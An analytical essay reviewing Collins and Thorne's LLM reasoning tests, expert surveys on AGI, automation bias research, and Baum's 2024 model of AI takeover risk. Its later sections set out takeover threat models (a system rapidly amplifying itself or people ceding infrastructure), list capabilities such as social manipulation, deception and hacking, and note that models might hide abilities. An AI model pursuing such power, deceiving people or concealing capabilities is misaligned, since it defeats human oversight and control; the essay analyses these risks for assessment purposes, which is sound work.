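By 2025 Collins had accepted that LLMs are fluent and was looking for their limits elsewhere. Collins and Thorne set a new version of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about a game show. A car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the other two. The contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers the contestant a switch to box B. The contestant should accept, because box A still has its original one-in-three chance of holding the car, so box B now has a two-in-three chance.

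In the new version, the few survivors of an apocalypse play the game. Collins and Thorne put it to 20 LLMs in the last week of April 2025, and all 20 advised switching. Several mentioned the apocalypse only to say that it made no difference. By contrast, all ten human answers that Collins and Thorne kept for analysis raised the possibility that a survivor would prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. Anyone who wants a goat should stay with box A, which holds one with probability two thirds. One respondent proposed switching to box C, where a goat was already visible.

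Fourteen people replied. Collins and Thorne discarded two answers that gave only a yes or no, and two more from people who had started to dispute the solution to the original puzzle. These exclusions make the humans look slightly better, because the two people who disputed the original solution were doing more or less what Collins and Thorne criticise in the machines. Even with all four included, ten of the 14 people thought of the goat's value and none of the 20 models did, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The models were less varied than 20 unrelated ones would be, since six were versions of ChatGPT and four were versions of Gemini.

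A bigger problem is that the people and the machines did not face the same task. Collins and Thorne explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people before asking the new question. Someone who has just heard the answer and is then asked again, with an apocalypse added, will naturally suppose that the apocalypse matters, and the models got no such hint. The contestant's goal is also missing from the question. The survivors "agreed to play the Monty Hall game", and in that game the car is the prize, so advising a switch is a defensible answer. The best response would have been to point out that the goal was not stated. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that the models of early 2025 tended to assume the contestant wanted the car when most people questioned that assumption, but not that the models were unable to reason about the goat once somebody mentioned it.

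Those models are now more than a year and a half old, but a correct answer from a newer one would prove little. Collins and Thorne predicted that LLMs would solve the puzzle within a year or two of publication, because people would discuss it and the models would learn from the discussion. In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT an earlier variant in which the doors were made of glass, so that the contestant could see the car, and ChatGPT still recommended switching. LLMs got it right about a year later. Collins and Thorne attribute the improvement to what people had written about Fraser's puzzle in the meantime, or to manual corrections by developers.

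This is a sensible warning about famous puzzles, but Collins and Thorne's own paper contains a counterexample. Collins also tried a version with opaque doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, leaving a trail. ChatGPT handled it "perfectly". Probably no one had written about that version before, and Collins and Thorne admit that they don't know how ChatGPT did it. The natural explanation is that it had learned something more general from the glass doors than the answer to one puzzle.

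The apocalypse result also has a second possible explanation, which is in tension with the first. Models sometimes miss a small change to a familiar problem and answer the familiar version instead. Nikhil Anand told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in a box with a nuclear isotope, and asked for the probability that the cat would be alive a day later. GPT-4o answered 50%, as if the question were about Schrödinger's cat. If the apocalypse failure had the same cause, the problem was too much writing about Monty Hall rather than too little about the apocalypse. Better training might fix this without anyone discussing the particular puzzle. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give people and machines the same instructions and a large set of unpublished puzzles, some close to famous ones and some not.

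### Problems that nobody had solved

From this, Collins and Thorne draw the general conclusion that "LLMs fail" when people ask new kinds of questions that nobody has discussed in writing. They argue that the models seem to be getting cleverer only because people are getting cleverer and writing down the results. In their view, LLMs may be better than people at librarianship, but they do not do the original thinking in a PhD.

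*Synthese* accepted the paper in February 2026, and a hard test of it soon came from mathematics. In May, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

The claim holds on a narrow reading. Mathematicians had discussed the unit distance problem for 80 years, so it was not a new kind of question, and the model could draw on earlier attempts. But nobody had written down the answer, so the model's success cannot come only from absorbing published solutions.

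Collins and Thorne allow one exception. In fields they call hypernormal, such as molecular biology, researchers agree so completely on methods and assumptions by the end of a PhD that progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles. Time and money limit this work, but it does not depend on creativity or on persuading colleagues. Collins and Thorne see no reason why machines that master games with fixed rules should not contribute to such research, and they say that any field in which computers produce new knowledge "must be close to" hypernormal.

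Mathematics fits half of this description. Mathematicians agree so closely on what counts as a proof that a computer can check one, which also gives a machine a reliable signal of success to practise against, but they agree much less on how to find a proof. If the unit distance problem had needed only time and resources, someone would probably have settled it long ago. Another example is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, which people found with an AI model in 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force. So either hypernormal fields can require a great deal of creativity, or machines can be creative outside them. Collins and Thorne could avoid this choice by calling a field hypernormal whenever a machine succeeds in it, but then their claim would no longer predict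 anything.

These results have little bearing on whether a machine can pick up knowledge that experts have never put into words, but there is some evidence on that too. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes experiments in which LLMs inferred experts' unspoken know-how from their behavior. The guidance the models then wrote improved decisions and narrowed the gap between novices and experts more than the experts' own explanations did. A machine that learns from records can therefore sometimes acquire unwritten knowledge, provided that the knowledge leaves traces in what people do.

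This know-how is closest to what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which someone could make explicit. He can still hold that collective tacit knowledge, such as the physicists' sense of which fringe papers to ignore, is different. Collins and Thorne say it is very hard to see how computers could contribute to a subject like the science of Covid lockdowns, where the answer depends on what a population values and will put up with, and experts keep disagreeing however long they talk. Good advice from a model on such a question would weaken their argument more than a proof of another theorem would, although the experts might not agree that the advice was good.

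## Expert opinion and what the argument means for AI risk

Baum could not draw on these experiments when he wrote his review in 2020. His main evidence that AI can manage without much social contact was a survey he had helped run in March 2009. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports this survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington DC for researchers who want to build artificial general intelligence. Baum cites their answers against (b), the claim that an AI must take part in society to master language.

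### A survey of 21 AGI researchers

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), in *h+ Magazine*, described the respondents. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students. Six led research at independent AI organisations or information technology organisations, two did research at large corporations, one was an administrator at a non-profit organisation and one a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

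One question was whether the first AGIs would need a physical robot body, a virtual robot body in a simulated world, or only a minimal embodiment that exchanges text or speech. Baum reports that most respondents thought the minimal option would probably suffice, which means at least 11 of the 21 if everyone answered. The magazine article says only that a few respondents were "highly bullish on robotics" and the rest thought robotics probably unnecessary, so some of the rest may have favored a virtual body.

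The question does not quite test Collins's claim, which is that a machine must take part in social life. He thinks a minimal body is enough for that, and a robot could work alone in a warehouse without ever joining a group. The answers therefore count more against Dreyfus than against Collins. They do bear on the book's emphasis on face-to-face contact, where Baum expects Collins to disagree. But they give little support to Baum's broader suspicion that AI needs only "relatively limited interaction", because a system with a minimal body could still interact with people all day.

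The AGI-09 survey's sample is another weakness. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reissue of an older survey report by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, notes that participants answered on paper and not anonymously, and that the response rate is unknown. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* says that people at such a conference are probably "highly selected" for optimism about when human-level AI will arrive. Müller and Bostrom's own poll supports this. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of their 170 respondents came from an AGI conference and typically predicted human-level machine intelligence earlier than the others. By contrast, in a 2006 poll of academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on AGI, 41% said computers would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said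 they never would.

The AGI-09 group's forecasts have a mixed record. The median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing a Turing test by 2020 and an even chance by 2040. The organisers told participants who asked that this meant an hour-long test, so LLMs' success in five-minute games doesn't show that they can pass it. Still, the optimists now look, if anything, slightly too cautious. One respondent thought AI might produce Nobel-quality science before it passed the Turing test, because passing also requires a machine to "fake a lot of human idiosyncrasies". That fits Jones and Bergen's finding that GPT-4.5 needed a persona to pass.

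The group did worse at predicting how AI would reach human level. No specific technique on the list, which included neural networks, had strong support from more than a few people, and most preferred to combine several approaches. Most also thought that an extra $100 billion a year in funding would make little difference. (Some questionnaires mistakenly gave the figure as $1 billion.) Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, attributes recent advances largely to increased spending on computing power. The respondents may well have been right that AI doesn't need a body, since LLMs learned to converse without one. But the people Baum relied on had foreseen neither the technique nor the spending that produced those LLMs, so their majority view was weak evidence in 2020.

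### Later surveys

By the time Baum returned to the subject in 2024, he had a better source on (a), the claim that deep learning cannot master human language. Carla Zoe Cremer had questioned AI researchers about deep learning and published the results in 2021. According to Baum's summary, the researchers disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The main point of dispute was whether it can handle all types of intelligence. That question is broader than (a), but the disagreement shows that specialists had no consensus for Baum to defer to.

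A later survey gives limited support to his scepticism. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that more than three-quarters of respondents doubted that enlarging existing AI systems would be enough on its own to produce AGI. More than 60% thought human-level reasoning would require a blend of neural networks and symbolic AI, which encodes logical rules directly. Marcus and Davis had recommended something similar. But developers also train models on tasks and connect them to other software. A researcher could doubt that scale alone will suffice and still expect deep learning, with changes of this kind, to produce AGI.

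In the review, Baum suggested asking AGI experts and other AI researchers for their current views and their reactions to Collins's argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and measured how their views shifted when they encountered different arguments about AI safety. A similar survey could present Collins's argument about socialisation and ask separately about bodies, conversation and group membership, which the 2009 question combined.

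### Ethics, science and who brings up the machines

The review doesn't estimate the risk from AGI, but Baum thinks long-term AI deserves attention now because its effects could be profound. He would emphasize its ethical importance rather than the scientific importance that Collins emphasizes. He wants people to ask which techniques and capabilities the field should pursue at all, and says readers who care about that question "must look elsewhere".

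This fits his position in a long-running dispute over whether AI ethics should focus on present harms or on more powerful future systems. Baum would rather play the dispute down and work on problems both camps share, such as getting AI researchers to take social consequences seriously. He applies the same idea to policy in his 2024 paper, where he says misinformation, bias and the low-paid labour behind LLMs deserve attention alongside the risk of an AI takeover. He recommends strong governance institutions because they would help with all of these problems.

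Collins later gave an ethical justification, which Baum did not consider, for the "bad advice" to run AI like gravitational physics. Collins observed in 2024 that Silicon Valley keeps its mechanisms secret to make a profit, whereas gravitational wave physicists continually display theirs for inspection. If a company claims to have stopped its model from inventing facts, he wants outsiders to know how. This would make the public safer as well as improve the science.

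The comparison with physics does not hold for misuse. Publishing the design of a better gravitational wave detector endangers nobody, but some AI research could help people build dangerous systems. Baum deliberately left such details out of his 2024 paper. His criticism is right on this point, because AI needs rules about what to build and publish that gravitational physics has never needed.

By then Collins was also asking political questions. If developers socialise a model after its initial training by training it on approved answers, someone has to choose those answers. OpenAI said it wanted GPT-4's default behaviour to reflect "a wide swath of users' values" and planned to consult the public. Collins asked who would count as the public. He thought the wealthy founders of AI companies were making these decisions, and he called it politically irresponsible to leave such decisions to "the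 whim of the rich" and the market. His example was Elon Musk, who bought Twitter and restored Donald Trump's account. Someone else could buy OpenAI or Google, or hack into their systems.

Collins also feared the reverse, that machines would socialise people. Someone who talks mostly to fluent machines may gradually absorb their values, or those of whoever controls them, and the groups that teach people who they are could dissolve. He found this more terrifying than a superintelligence that enslaves humanity, because slaves know they are slaves and can revolt. He relies mainly on a comparison with social media and gives no evidence that LLMs have changed anyone's values in this way. Still, Baum's charge that Collins neglects social consequences is much less true of the 2024 paper than of the book.

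### The Surrender and automation bias

The book's subtitle is *Against Humanity's Surrender to Computers*. Baum illustrates the Surrender with Collins's complaint about customer service workers who mindlessly follow their computer's instructions and so help customers less than they could. In another example, an airline's computer did not match "Harry" with "Harold", and according to Timms, Collins had to buy a new ticket.

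Baum cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera for the research on automation bias that Collins leaves out. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains for clinical work. A clinician makes an error of commission by following bad advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an error of omission by failing to act because the computer did not prompt them to.

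The research also helps explain why people defer, which the word "surrender" does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions that people may overlook signs of error or believe that the system's judgement is better than their own. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. An employer could therefore reduce the problem by making corrections easier, without changing the computer or anyone's opinion of it.

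*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy, complicates Collins's picture. The 1,592 members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of distrusting the AI too much and rejecting correct advice. However, the experiment measured only errors of commission. Training also does not reliably protect people. The article on psychologists cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced LLM showed significant automation bias even when the model was wrong.

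But automation bias covers only part of what Collins means. A participant in an experiment can ignore the computer, but a clerk at an airline desk may know that Harry is Harold and still have no authority to issue the ticket. Psychological research on misplaced trust will not help that clerk. Timms's complaint about the power of large organisations is more relevant, as is the British Post Office scandal, an example Collins used in 2024. The Post Office prosecuted branch managers for missing money when the fault lay in its accounting software. It believed the software even though many of the managers had disputed the figures.

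Collins added that LLMs make the problem worse because their fluency makes them harder to resist, while they can still make "the occasional devastating mistake". This point is more convincing than the book's assumption that the computer is less capable than its user. AI now outperforms most people at many tasks, and deferring to it is sometimes the right decision. It is hard for users to know when, and the West Point study suggests that they err toward both too much and too little deference.

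### Baum's analysis of takeover risk

Baum returned to the limits of deep learning in a paper on AI takeover, which *Risk Analysis* published online in 2024 and in print in 2025. He defines an AI takeover catastrophe as an event in which one or more AI systems take control of the world, so that people can no longer decide their own fate or switch the systems off, and then use that control in a way that causes catastrophe.

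He describes two ways this could happen. A single system might rapidly increase its own abilities and overpower everyone. Or people might hand more and more of the economy and infrastructure to many connected systems, benefiting at first, until they could not remove the automation or survive without it. This gradual version partly resembles Collins's fear of machines socialising people, since in both cases people give up control without noticing a decisive moment. Unlike Collins's scenario, which requires only that people converse with machines, Baum's requires machines to run factories and power grids.

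Nobody knows what an AI takeover would require. Baum took seven characteristics from earlier theoretical work, much of it by Nick Bostrom, and compared them with published evidence about LLMs.

| Characteristic | What the AI could do | LLMs in Baum's 2024 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| C1 Intelligence amplification | Increase its own cognitive abilities | Some success in narrow areas such as coding |
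| C2 Strategizing | Plan for distant goals against intelligent opponents | Poor even at basic planning |
| C3 Social manipulation | Get people or institutions to help it, knowingly or not | Substantial promise, including some skill at deception |
| C4 Hacking | Exploit security flaws for its own purposes | Useful to human hackers, but far from acting alone |
| C5 Technology research | Invent technologies that give it power over people | Useful to human scientists, but far from acting alone |
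| C6 Economic productivity | Earn resources or make human workers unnecessary | Substantial promise, but unreliable and loss-making |
| C7 Dangerous goals | Pursue goals that would lead to catastrophe | Unresolved |

He combines them in a simple formula:

R = P_T(C1 … C6) × P_K(C7)

R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe. P_T is the probability that the AI is able to take over, which depends on the first six characteristics. P_K is the probability that catastrophe follows if it is able to, which depends on the system's goals. Baum gives no numbers, but if P_T were one in a thousand and P_K were one half, R would be one in two thousand. Multiplying the two is ordinary probability. The hard part is working out how the six characteristics combine into P_T when they assist one another. For example, skill at manipulation helps with hacking because an attacker can trick someone into revealing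 a password.

The two factors also depend on each other. An LLM with no understanding of the world might never form the goal of controlling it, which would make P_K low, but it would probably also be incapable of a takeover. Baum thinks a model that understood the world well enough to take over might well have dangerous goals.

He judged P_T to be low, and perhaps very low, for the LLMs of the time, mainly because they were bad at planning. For example, he noted that GPT-4 struggled to write a sentence that still made sense with its words in reverse order. He would not put the probability at zero because the models might have undiscovered abilities, might be hiding abilities, or might need fewer abilities than the theory implied.

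In the 2020 review, Baum thought Collins was probably right that deep learning could not master language. In the 2024 paper, he called language a "core competency" of LLMs and was reassured instead by their limits in planning and autonomous action. He still believed that deep learning had "seemingly fundamental limitations", which was partly why he expected the risk from future LLMs to be low. But his argument no longer relied much on the limit he and Collins had agreed on, and he did not discuss how that should affect confidence in the remaining ones.

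He accepted that he might be wrong. Because experts disagreed about whether larger deep learning systems could become highly capable, he thought it right to assign "some nontrivial probability" to the optimists' view. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance the optimists are right, and a 1% chance of a takeover catastrophe if they are. The total risk is then at least 0.2%, even if there is no risk when they are wrong. So someone who thinks deep learning is probably limited should still not treat the risk as zero.

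This argument needs some reason to take both sides seriously, and Baum warns that nobody may have real expertise on when LLMs will gain particular abilities or how likely a takeover is. He takes a stricter view of expert opinion here than he did in 2020. His warning weakens any precise estimate, including a confident estimate of zero.

### The warning signs in 2026

Baum did not think the evidence of 2024 justified extreme measures, such as enforcing a worldwide ban on new LLMs with airstrikes, which could itself start a war. He recommended watching for warning signs, including growth in the abilities on his list and attempts by AI systems to acquire power. LLMs performing most of the research at the frontier of LLM development would have been "a much bigger concern" to him than anything he had found, but in 2024 that research depended on people and on huge industrial investment.

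By late 2026, AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research. This falls short of Baum's condition if people still choose the questions and judge the results, but it comes much closer to it than the narrow experiments he reviewed. AI's recent mathematical proofs are also hard to describe as mere assistance to human researchers. Baum's evidence on planning is out of date too. Models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires some planning, although these tasks rarely involve an opponent trying to stop them.

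His low estimate was for GPT-4-generation systems and should not be applied to current ones. By his own method, P_T must now be higher, though the evidence does not show by how much. That evidence concerns AI's capabilities, not its goals, so it does not settle P_K.

Baum suggested that warning signs could trigger a halt to further development until the danger was resolved. He did not say how large a change in any of the seven characteristics would be enough, so two people could agree about everything AI did in 2026 and still disagree about whether to halt development.
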